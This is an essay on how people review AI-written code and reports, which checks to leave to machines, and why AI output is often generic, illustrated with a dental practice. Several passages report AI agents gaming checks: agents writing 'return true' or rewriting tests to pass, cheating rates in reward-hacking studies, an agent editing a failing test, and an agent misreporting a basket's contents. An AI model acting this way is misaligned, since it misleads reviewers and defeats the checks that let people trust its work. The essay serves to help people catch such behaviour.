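Two approaches look better. The first is to give reviewers evidence without a verdict. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw only the evidence and search results that an AI had gathered did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, at least on the questions where the AI was unsure. The second is to show reviewers what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first solutions had fared halfway through the experiment, and the catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. Participants ran extra checks as often as before but chose better ones. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since every participant got the feedback. Teams can still easily try this by giving each reviewer a monthly list of the faults they missed.

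### Reviewing a code change and a report, step by step

Reviewers will miss some things, so they have to choose where to look. Two invented examples show how. In the first, the dental software team's agent has written a pull request that lets patients move an appointment by replying to the reminder text. In the second, a consultant has used a chat model to draft a report for a chain of dental practices on whether to open on Saturdays.

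The reviewer reads the request before the work, because a fluent draft makes the question it answers seem like the one that was asked. The code request says "offer the patient the next free slot". The code does this correctly, but it would offer a twenty-minute gap to a patient with an hour booked for a crown. The reviewer takes this to whoever wrote the request, who adds that the new slot must be at least as long as the old one. The consulting partner likewise reads the client's email first, which asked whether Saturdays would be profitable. Most of the draft discusses whether patients would like them, so the partner treats the profit estimate on page nine as the report. This part of the job seems to be growing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort on whether a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

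**Reviewers need evidence that the code works.** Osmani argues in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) that this evidence should arrive with the pull request, and that without it the author has only moved the work to someone else. Passing tests are weak evidence if the agent wrote them, and so is the agent's own account of what it did. One participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked an agent to order food and believed its log entry that three items were in the basket, when there were only two. A code reviewer can therefore work out the correct result for one awkward case in advance and ask the author to run it. For example, if a customer wants an hour-long appointment and this week has only twenty-minute gaps, the system should offer next week.

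A report is sound if its conclusion follows from its numbers and still holds when they change slightly. Suppose opening on a Saturday costs a practice £2,100, with room for twenty appointments at £150 each. The practice breaks even at fourteen appointments, or 70% full. A draft report assumes 80%, which gives a surplus of £300, and recommends opening. A partner who recalculates at 65% finds a loss of £150, and can see that the recommendation depends on the assumed occupancy.

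A good reviewer ranks the parts of the work by how much harm an error in each would do, because length is a poor guide. A dozen lines of code that cancel a booking matter more than three hundred lines of screen layout.

| Attention | Code change | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Matching a phone number to a patient (families share phones); cancelling the old booking | Share of Saturday appointments filled; claim that staff contracts allow weekend work |
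| Read once | Wording of the texts | Competitors' opening hours |
| Skim | Layout of the staff screen | Background on the dental market |

*Beyond Code Generation* also recommends matching the checks on a whole change to its risk. A risky change may need independent tests, a review by the team that owns the code and a trial with a few users, while a change to the documentation needs far less.

In the top row, the code reviewer finds that the program cancels the old appointment before it has secured the new one. If another patient takes the new slot in between, the first patient has no appointment. The tests missed this because they involve one patient at a time. The partner notices that the paragraph that supports the 80% figure switches from appointments to patients.

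**Checking claims against their sources.** According to a pull request's description, a new texting feature respects the team's existing opt-out list. The reviewer searches the code and finds that the AI agent has created a second, empty list, so patients who opted out last year would start getting texts. A partner reviewing a document opens the survey cited in a footnote and finds that 80% of patients said they would like Saturday appointments, but the survey has no data on how many such appointments practices fill.

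After Deloitte admitted errors in a report for the Australian government and corrected it, academics objected that some of the replacement references had little to do with the text, according to Byteside's *Accountable for every sloppy word* (2025). Checking that the references existed would not have caught this. Wrong figures can be similarly hard to notice. The errors planted in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) included a number from an old period, a year-to-date total in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, and swapped digits. The AI agents reviewing the work caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, though these rates may not carry over to people. A partner with time for three lookups should spend them on the numbers the recommendation depends on.

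**Accept, return or discard.** The reviewer returns the code with two faults described precisely enough for the author to fix and test them, and returns the report with a request for real figures on filled appointments or, failing that, a recommendation to try six Saturdays at two practices. Discarding a draft makes sense when the request was wrong or the list of faults is longer than a better request would be. This used to waste a colleague's week and now may waste an hour of machine time. But a new draft needs a full review, whereas after a return the reviewer can often read only the changes, provided the agent has not rewritten the rest as well.

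Accepting AI-generated work also requires someone who can answer for it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who placed more weight on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving an AI-written change. They also valued a clear statement of who owned the change. These are stated preferences, and people may approve changes more readily when they are busy.

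### Signs that review is failing

Approval without comment is the easiest sign of cursory review to count. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Silently approving a two-line fix is fine, so the more useful count is how many large or risky changes are approved without comment. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an industry newsletter, reports complaints that some developers now approve anything on which the AI reviewer has no substantive comments, and that the colleagues who still read carefully are getting overloaded.

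Comments have become less frequent elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts human comments per thousand lines in open-source projects for AI research. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes. AI tends to write longer code, which lowers the rate even if reviewers are just as attentive, so the decline is at most suggestive evidence of less careful review.

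The second sign is a growing review queue. At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. At He and colleagues' firm, the slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025. That figure then fell because more changes skipped written human review. For changes that got a written human review, it peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, above the 63 of the period before. Managers should therefore track review times separately for changes that humans comment on.

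Reviewers also meet authors who cannot explain their own work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of respondents encountered this in at least half of their reviews, and 49% said it happened more often than before AI, against 26% who said less often. One interviewee's colleagues answered questions with "AI just did this and I left it like that". Reviewers used to go easier on colleagues whose code usually worked, but another interviewee now treats every change as if an intern had written it, since the author's name no longer shows how much thought went into it. Interviewees also complained that authors ignored their comments, though in the survey more people said this had become rarer than said it had become more common. The interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, so the problem may be worst for the few people who do most of the reviewing.

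Reviewers also notice their own reviews getting worse. Of the respondents, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often, and 56% found review more draining than before. The countermeasures that respondents found most helpful push work back to the author. The top two were expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them and giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Newman and colleagues point out that they measured what people found helpful, not whether faults went down.

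Nobody logs approvals in an office, and the signs of weak review usually come from outside. KPMG took down a published report after readers found AI hallucinations in it, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. Such documents almost certainly were reviewed, but only vaguely, according to AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA. A partner can catch weak review earlier by reading the comments on the last five drafts. If every comment concerns wording, nobody has been checking the figures. The partner can also ask the consultant where one number came from and wait while they find it, which takes a few minutes.

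## Deciding which checks to leave to machines

The strongest objection to the idea that employers will keep paying people to check work is that models can check it too, and they keep getting better at it. A program that reviews code doesn't become less thorough through fatigue, and it costs little to run on every change. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, automated reviews had overtaken human ones by 2026. Copilot alone does more than one in five of the code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

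### When evaluation becomes cheap

Richard Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Huddersfield, takes up the objection in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*. Jev is a model that the company TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. Given a document or a record, it returns a decision with a probability, such as "meets the refund policy, 0.94", that other software can act on. It doesn't write prose. TypeSafe named it after William Stanley Jevons, the Victorian economist who argued that more efficient use of coal could lead people to burn more of it. Hill hypothesises that cheap evaluation could likewise lead firms to evaluate more. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, against twenty criteria rather than three.

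Hill presents this as a hypothesis to test, and the speed and cost figures for Jev are TypeSafe's own. Even if the hypothesis is right, people may not check less. Suppose a clerk checks 100 of every 1,000 invoices. If a model reads all 1,000 and passes on the 15% that look odd, the clerk has 150 to check. If it passes on 5%, the clerk has 50.

On Hill's account, assessing something against a criterion now takes little effort. This includes most verification, where the objection is strong, and part of taste, since models can rank drafts. In an experiment by Addis and colleagues that Hill cites, ChatGPT rated people's creative work about as consistently as expert judges did, although its scores differed from theirs in level and spread. Hill separates this kind of assessment from deciding which considerations matter and from authorising the organisation to act on them. A model could confirm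 that a million appointment reminders went out exactly a day ahead, but that check would not reveal that the patients needed a week's notice.

Machine checks also depend on what the machine is shown. If a consultant's draft warns that its 80% figure comes from a survey of what patients said they would like, and the summary drops the warning, ten models that see only the summary can all approve it without making a mistake.

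Ten approvals may also carry far less information than ten independent ones. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their mistakes coincided so often that the nine votes together carried about as much information as two independent votes. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they all err on the same cases.

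A result from code review seems to point the other way, but it is compatible with Kohli's because the code review tools chose what to comment on, whereas Kohli's judges all answered the same question. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4% were each flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani reasonably concludes that a team should run two reviewers of different designs. But if most of the flags marked real faults, four tools that rarely find the same ones have probably missed many more.

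### AI reviewers in 207 open-source projects

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied what happened when AI reviewers joined existing projects. Of 2,490 active GitHub projects, they kept the 207 that had more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each of three periods, for a sample of 1.02 million pull requests. The first period ran from May 2022 until a language model first reviewed a change, the second until an agent first did, and the third until February 2026. An agent reviewer can look up the rest of the project and run tools before it comments.

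They measured speed as the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed. For quality they counted "review smells", six warning signs that a review may have gone badly:

- the decision took more than two days
- the change was longer than 500 lines
- reviewers asked for changes more than three times
- the description was empty or lacked context
- nobody but the author looked at it
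- one reviewer handled at least half of that author's changes

| How the project took up AI review | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change by the agent period | Changes with a smell before AI | Change by the agent period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 | 83.8% | +2.0 points (not significant) |
| Language models early, on nearly everything | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) | 83.6% | +4.4 points |
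| Little at first, then agents quickly | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 | 81.0% | +2.5 points (not significant) |

Two of the three groups reached decisions faster, and none had fewer smells. Some of the speedup may come from measuring it in days per thousand lines, because agents tended to review larger changes and that figure falls as changes grow. But at least some of the speedup is real, because changes that an agent reviewed first in those two groups were also less likely to wait more than two days.

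The quality result is weaker than it looks. In the later periods, 69% to 76% of changes that only people reviewed had a smell, against 78% to 94% of those with AI involved. Most of the difference comes from the last smell on the list, one reviewer handling half of an author's work, which a project triggers by design if it runs the same tool on every change. Zhong and colleagues worry that this narrows the range of views a change gets. This may be true, but they did not measure whether more faults got through. Their study is good evidence that review got faster, but it does not show that review got better.

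They also report that in 75% to 95% of the faster reviews, where agents reviewed first or several agents took part, the agents inspected the changes and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One such comment, posted just before the merge, was "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project kept human approval, but it is hard to see what the person checked.

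### Software factories, where nobody reads the code

StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company systems, has dropped human approval of its AI team's code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), says that people on the team must not write or review code, and calls the result a software factory. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) places the team at the "Dark Factory" level, the programmer Dan Shapiro's term for a team in which nobody looks at the code.

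The team first relied on ordinary tests, and the agents cheated. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing "return true", which makes the program report success whatever happens, or it can rewrite a test stored alongside the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code. For the dental software, a scenario might be that a patient pays a deposit, cancels two days ahead and gets the money back.

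Agents run the scenarios many times, and a language model helps judge the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. If 970 of 1,000 runs would, satisfaction is 97%. Somebody still has to look at the other thirty runs, because the figure doesn't show whether those patients saw a slow page or paid twice.

The team also had agents build working copies of the outside services its product connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies and test failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services. Few firms would have paid programmers to build such copies by hand. Building them with agents is probably the idea most worth borrowing, even for a team that still reads its code.

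Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) reports that people in this factory still design the specifications, curate the scenarios and watch the scores. Osmani describes a former senior Meta engineer, Kun Chen, who merges about forty changes a day and has largely stopped reading them, but writes long plans before the agents start. Chen works alone and has no old system to worry about.

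The approach is expensive. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, or about $250,000 over a working year. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or outages, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the software is.

Current models do still cheat and guess, at rates that vary a great deal:

- **Cheating when the tests are visible.** Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% of agents cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.
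- **Cheating by model.** In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.
- **Guessing.** When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 51% of the time, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models.

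The cheating rates come from tests designed to expose cheating, so they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary code changes. They still matter when choosing a model, and they show why a team that stops reading code needs checks that the agents cannot see or edit.

### An automatic gate before human review

Most teams are nowhere near a factory. They have an old system, people and agents working on it together, and reviewers with too much to read. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (October 2026), Cate Huston tried to work out what a machine could check before a person spent time on a change. Huston, a former Google engineer who has run large engineering organisations, chose an open-source team she knew well.

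Claude agents went through 4,176 review comments that twelve reviewers had written over about twenty months. They sorted the recurring complaints into 67 themes and turned these into 57 checks. They set aside another sixteen norms that authors had disputed at least once, and recommended that no machine enforce them. Huston then had the agents apply the checks to the roughly 500 changes merged since the start of September, using the version of each change that its first reviewer saw.

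More than half the changes failed at least one check. The agents counted about 700 problems, 71% of which neither a person nor the team's existing review bots had mentioned.

| Kind of check | Number of checks | Problems that people or bots raised | Problems that people raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement calls, such as what happens when two things run at once | 12 | 75% | 43% |
| Style rules | 11 | 32% | 22% |
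| Missing tests | 8 | 14% | 9% |
| Mechanical rules that a script can apply | 26 | 10% | 5% |

Reviewers did best where rules are hardest to write, although the comparison slightly favours them because the agents had derived the checks from these reviewers' own comments and could see the review history. The mechanical problems that people missed are the obvious ones to leave to machines. Reviewers were also inconsistent. In 65 cases, a reviewer flagged a problem in one change and let the same problem through in another.

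Huston then looked at whether the missed problems had caused harm. Of 345 unflagged problems that the agents could trace, twenty were followed by a bug fix, hotfix or revert on the same lines. At the rate for other new code in the same changes, about seventeen would have been. Only about half of the twenty fixes were plausibly related to the check, and the clearest cases were missing tests. The follow-up lasted between two and 42 days, which is too short to reveal the problems caused by code that is merely hard to maintain.

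If that result holds elsewhere, a gate with all 57 checks would mostly make authors fix harmless things. It would still spare reviewers from raising them, but a team would do better to start with the missing tests and add rules only when a fault gets through. Huston also found that the reviewers did not agree with each other, and only half of them ever raised the most common rule about code structure. A team has to decide whether it wants a rule like that before automating it.

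### Four questions for sorting checks

If two competent people would always agree on the right result, a program should do the checking, on every change. But someone has to decide what the right result is. Suppose a dental practice refunds deposits to patients who give 24 hours' notice. A patient with a 9 a.m. appointment on Monday cancels at 8 a.m. on Sunday, 25 hours ahead, but the practice is closed the whole time and cannot fill the slot. The practice has to decide whether this patient gets a refund before a program can check that the rule is applied correctly.

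**What does a miss cost?** A person's reading pays for itself when

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that a serious fault remains after the machine checks, q is the chance that the person finds it, L is the loss if it gets through and c is the cost of the person's time. Suppose one payment change in fifty still has such a fault, a reviewer finds 40% of them (close to the rate in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues), a miss costs £10,000 and half an hour of reading costs £30. The reading is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × £10,000, or £80, so it is worth doing. If a miss would cost £1,000, it is worth £8 and the team should skip it.

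**Does the checker share the author's blind spots?** Suppose the team adds a second AI reviewer, which catches three-quarters of the remaining faults. Then p falls to 0.5% and the human reading is worth £20, which is less than it costs. For faults of that kind, the objection is right. But if the new reviewer resembles the model that wrote the code and catches only a tenth of the remaining faults, p is 1.8% and the reading is still worth £72. A team can estimate which case it is in by planting a few known faults and counting how many each reviewer finds. It helps to use a different model as the reviewer, or to check the code against a different source of evidence, such as the card company's record of payments.

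People miss things too, but not always the same things as a model. Osmani points out that a model reviews the code that exists and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down. Someone who has worked at a dental reception desk might notice such a requirement.

Employers have reason to keep a person responsible for the result even where the machine is the better checker, and they may go on paying for that responsibility after checking has become cheap. Osmani notes that nobody can page a model at three in the morning. When patients pay twice, somebody has to be able to switch the feature off, explain the problem to the practices and decide on refunds. That person doesn't have to read every line, but does need enough time and information to refuse a change. Hill warns that accountability provides little assurance without both, and an engineer who approves sixty changes a day doesn't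 have the time.

Software can also take decisions away from the person who is supposed to make them. If a firm lets a model like Jev act alone whenever it gives a probability above 0.9, nobody sees those cases. Whoever chose the 0.9 threshold made the decision for all of them, so the firm should record that person's name with the threshold.

### Ten checks on a payment feature

The dental team's agent has written a feature that takes a £20 deposit when a patient books and returns it if the patient cancels in time. The pull request is 900 lines long. Before anyone reads it, the team decides which checks to leave to machines.

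| Check | Can a test settle it? | Cost of a miss | Who or what checks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The code stores amounts in whole pence | Yes | Medium | Script on every change | Payments engineer |
| 2. Patients who cancel in time get £20 back, and others don't | Yes, once the practice has chosen the rule | Medium | Automated test | Product manager |
| 3. Tapping "pay" twice charges once | Yes | High | Test on a copy of the card service; engineer reads the code | Payments engineer |
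| 4. The card service takes the money but its reply gets lost | Mostly | High | Scenario that the agent cannot see; engineer reads the code | Payments engineer |
| 5. Card numbers never end up in the system's logs | Partly, because a scan finds only known patterns | Very high | Scan, AI reviewer from another maker, security engineer | Security engineer |
| 6. Only authorised staff can issue refunds | Yes, for the roles on the list | High | Test for each role; engineer checks the list | Payments engineer |
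| 7. The agent has not weakened any existing test | Partly | High | Script lists changed tests; engineer reads them | Payments engineer |
| 8. The new code doesn't duplicate old code | No | Low now, higher later | AI reviewer; engineer samples one change in five | Team lead |
| 9. Patients understand that they can get the deposit back | No | Medium | Receptionist tries the page on five patients | Product manager |
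| 10. Patients who have never missed an appointment should pay a deposit too | No | High | Practice manager, before anyone writes code | Practice manager |

Machines handle checks 1 and 2 alone once someone has supplied the rules. A machine and a person both do checks 3 to 7, and the person reads only the relevant parts, perhaps 150 of the 900 lines. Only an AI reviewer reads the remaining lines, which are mostly screens and layout.

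Check 7 is easy to leave out. If the agent changes how refunds work and an old test fails, it may edit the test to match the new behaviour, and then all the tests pass. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

The order of work matters most for check 4. If the engineer lets the agent write the scenario, the program and the test may both rest on the same wrong assumption, such as that a missing reply means the payment failed. The program would then charge the patient again, and the test would pass. To avoid this, the engineer first writes down what should happen (ask the card service whether the payment went through before trying again), then lets the agent write everything else.

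The team should revisit the table, because both the models and the code change. A simple way is to have an engineer read in full some of the changes that only machines reviewed each month. If thirty such changes turn up no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 10%, by the statistical rule of thumb of three divided by the number checked. That assumes the engineer spots every fault. An engineer who spots 40% of them can rule out only rates above about 25%, so on payment code the team needs a good many clean months before it stops reading for checks 3 to 7.

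## Recognising generic output and getting something better

Even if the deposit feature passes all ten checks, the page that explains it to patients could read like those on other dental websites. Generic output is competent work that closely resembles what the same models give everyone else and does not fit the particular case. It is hard to spot because each example looks fine on its own. A practice manager who gets the slogan "Gentle care for the whole family" may like it, and will only find out how common it is by looking at other practices' websites.

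### Why different people get similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a motto, fifty times each. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. On their similarity scale, identical answers score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's fifty answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and models from two rival companies both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" to sell phone cases.

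Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, agree that answers tend to be similar but argue that the similarity scores exaggerate this. Two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, so they score about 0.7 even when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. On that view, scores of 0.71 to 0.82 between models are weak evidence of sameness. Some of the effect remains, because pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

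Nobody knows whether people would do any better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them. When they asked fifteen newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be copying a human habit, but their answers still don't help someone who needs a fresh image.

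Jiang and colleagues did not test the causes, but they suggest that companies train on overlapping data, some of it written by other models. The later stage of training, which steers a model towards answers that people approve of, may also contribute. Suppose 25 people score two slogans out of five. All of them give the first a 4. Ten give the second a 5 and fifteen give it a 3, for an average of 3.8. Training towards the average favours the first slogan, even though the ten people who gave the second a 5 may be the patients the practice wants.

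This example is simplified, but real raters do disagree. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, the ratings differed widely. Reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, matched people's average scores less well on the answers people disagreed about.

A third cause of generic output is that requests tend to be short, which users can change. Jiang and colleagues took their requests from real conversations and kept only those of 15 to 200 characters. A request that short includes almost no detail about the case, so the model has to fill the gaps with whatever is usual.

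### Good in each case, worth less in a thousand copies

In 2024, Doshi and Hauser published an experiment in which some writers could get ideas for a short story from a language model. The help made individual stories more creative, so each writer had a good reason to accept it, but it made the stories as a group more alike. The same happens with a slogan, which is meant to distinguish one practice from the next, or with a market analysis that every competitor has also read.

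The book market is the best place to see this. Amazon's new e-books rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarises work by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel. Average quality, which they measured mainly by how many readers had rated each book, fell. But the number of good books can rise even as the average falls. If the share of good books drops from 10% to 5% while the total grows from 1,000 to 3,000, readers have 150 good books instead of 100. In the data, the 200th-best new book in a category and month improved, while the top 100 did not.

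The estimated benefit to readers has shrunk with each revision. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) first calculated in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that language models could eventually raise the value readers get from books, beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. The summary puts the gain at 5% to 10%. The current version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain from AI books modest. It also attributes most of the difference in readership between AI and other books to who writes them, which means many of the AI books that sold poorly would probably have done so without AI.

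In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues studied how the extra books affect everyone else's. They ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published novels and matched the novels to daily sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales. None disclosed the AI text, so buyers were not reacting to a label. These books' share of sales still rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

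Meanwhile, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 90-day earnings for books with no detected AI text fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. They rose 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and was least common. This fits the idea that cheap books dilute the market, but ordinary competition from more human authors would also lower earnings per book. The study also relies on detectors to sort the books, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that their accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text.

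### Workslop, or generic work sent to a colleague

Employees usually have to deal with the reports they are sent, even dull ones. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. Forty per cent had received some in the past month, and each case took about two hours to deal with, according to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*. The company estimates the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. At those rates, a firm of 10,000 people would lose about $9 million a year (10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12).

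That total rests on people's own estimates of lost time, and BetterUp sells a remedy. The survey also doesn't estimate how many hours empty memos took up before AI, so it can't show how much of the $9 million is new. An academic paper, *Workslop*, surveyed 962 desk workers and got similar results, with 38% receiving workslop and losing about 3.4 hours a month.

More usefully, the paper found that 52.7% of respondents admitted to sending some workslop. This was more common among people who trusted AI a great deal, had little say over how they used it, worked in organisations that encouraged AI, and did not feel safe speaking up. These are correlations, but they fit the explanation in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) that management is to blame rather than the technology. (Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive.) Managers who ask for more documents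 without ever saying what they are for should expect workslop.

Recipients also thought the sender was a less reliable colleague. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees, makes it fairly clear that people want ready expertise from AI and want their human colleagues to own the result. One respondent wrote, "People need to stand behind what they produce".

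### Whether readers mark it down

Most experiments on this question test what happens when people learn that AI made something. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two 200-word stories, both written by the same model. Some read that a human had written the story, some that an AI had, and some saw no author. Their average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 out of seven, respectively, and the differences could be due to chance. Readers guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as human and six when it was labelled as AI. People who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more, though enjoying it may have led them to assume that someone had worked hard on it.

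Colleagues judge AI use more harshly than readers of fiction do. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, had 961 US workers assess the same email summarising a business proposal. When a note disclosed that AI had helped, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the sender for an important project. People whose own workplaces celebrated AI use hardly saw the sender as lazier for using it. The penalty therefore depends a good deal on the workplace, and people in less welcoming ones have a reason to keep quiet about using AI.

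In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people rated answers from four unnamed models and bid for access to them. A random draw set the price, and people bought only if their bid was higher, so they had no reason to understate what they would pay. They had consistent preferences about style, but did not bid significantly more for answers they found better written. Karim concludes that buyers now expect good style rather than pay extra for it. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

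None of these experiments tests the effect of sameness. Each participant in the story experiment read only one story, and a story can be enjoyable even if many others resemble it. A better test would give people twenty proposals, fifteen of them generic, and ask which one they would buy.

### When buyers stop checking

Better work can keep its price if buyers can tell it apart. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models when they would bother to try. A buyer checks a piece of work only if

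g × Δq ≥ c_v,

where Δq is how much more careful work is worth to the buyer than generic work, c_v is the cost of checking one piece, and g is how well a check distinguishes the two, from 0 (no help) to 1 (always right).

Suppose a careful report on Saturday opening is worth £1,000 to a dental chain and a generic one £400, so Δq is £600. A check costs £150 and returns g × Δq. If g is 0.5, a check returns £300, so the chain checks. As generated reports include more plausible footnotes and figures, g falls. At 0.2, a check returns £120, which is less than it costs, so the chain stops checking.

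Once buyers stop checking, every report sells for the average value of what is on the market. If a share λ of the reports are careful, the price is

p = λ × £1,000 + (1 − λ) × £400.

Say a careful report costs £700 to produce and a generic one £50.

| Share of careful reports | Price of any report | Profit on a careful report | Profit on a generic report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £880 | £180 | £830 |
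| 60% | £760 | £60 | £710 |
| 50% | £700 | £0 | £650 |
| 40% | £640 | −£60 | £590 |

Once the share of careful reports falls below 50%, careful consultants lose money on every report and leave. The share then drops further and the price falls towards £400. A chain would pay £800 for a careful report, and the consultant would gladly accept that price, but the chain can't tell whether it is getting one.

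Cao's examples suggest that the stakes matter. Lawyers still check AI-drafted filings because courts punish invented citations, which makes Δq large. Academic reviewers check less well when they have too many papers to review. Of 300 submissions examined from a 2026 machine-learning conference, at least 50 had made-up references, even though three to five experts had reviewed each one.

The model leaves out what buyers learn afterwards. A chain that opens on Saturdays and loses money will know within months that the report was poor, and other chains will hear about it. Cao acknowledges that reputation can keep careful producers in business. The decline is therefore most likely where buyers never learn how good the work was, as with background reports that nobody acts on. The book data fit the model, but they would also fit plain oversupply.

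Anyone selling careful work can also use the formula, by making their work cheaper to check. If the consultant attaches the booking data and the calculation, a check costs £60 instead of £150 and is worth doing even when g is only 0.2.

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argue in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that cheap AI output will make verified human work scarce and give it status, so buyers will pay more for things like a therapist's attention, a handmade bowl, or advice from a lawyer who is liable for it. Their best evidence is an auction study by Mandel and Imas, in which people bid less for artwork if they believed AI had been involved even slightly.

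The case for a premium on human work is reasonable for art and for professionals who carry legal responsibility, but weak for ordinary memos and web pages. The story experiment found no clear penalty, and buyers often can't tell where work came from. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that 55% of 32,352 workers surveyed in 47 countries had passed off AI-generated material as their own. McGurk and Khachaturov say that the premium depends on credible verification and may support few livelihoods. They also predict that demand for human work will rise as its price rises, as with some luxury goods, but admit that nobody has yet documented this.

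### Making something a rival could not have

Suppose a dental practice near a hospital wants more patients and asks a model for "a short welcome text for our website". It gets text that any practice could use, something like "Your smile is our priority. Our friendly, experienced team offers gentle care in a modern setting."

Before opening the model, the manager should write down what these patients need that others don't. "Nurses who finish a night shift at seven and want to be asleep by nine" is specific enough, but "good care" isn't, since all patients want it.

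The next step is to add facts that the model doesn't have. The receptionist may have noticed that hospital staff rarely book, because a shift can overrun and cost them the £20 deposit. The appointment book shows that the early morning is half empty. The hospital's staff entrance is four minutes away on foot. Ten lines of such facts will usually improve the output more than any clever wording of the request.

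With the facts in place, the manager asks for several versions built on different ideas, such as one on the early hours, one on the short walk and one on the deposit. Asking for "something more creative" does less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the study did not test whether the metaphors were better. Asking for a list may help more. Of the 37 comparisons for time in their data, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once.

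The manager picks the deposit version because losing £20 after a bad night is what puts these people off, and writes that reason down. Two nurses can confirm or reject it in five minutes, whereas nobody could check "I like this one". Writing down the reason also shows that the text depends on the practice agreeing to waive the deposit rule when a shift overruns, which prompting could not have settled.

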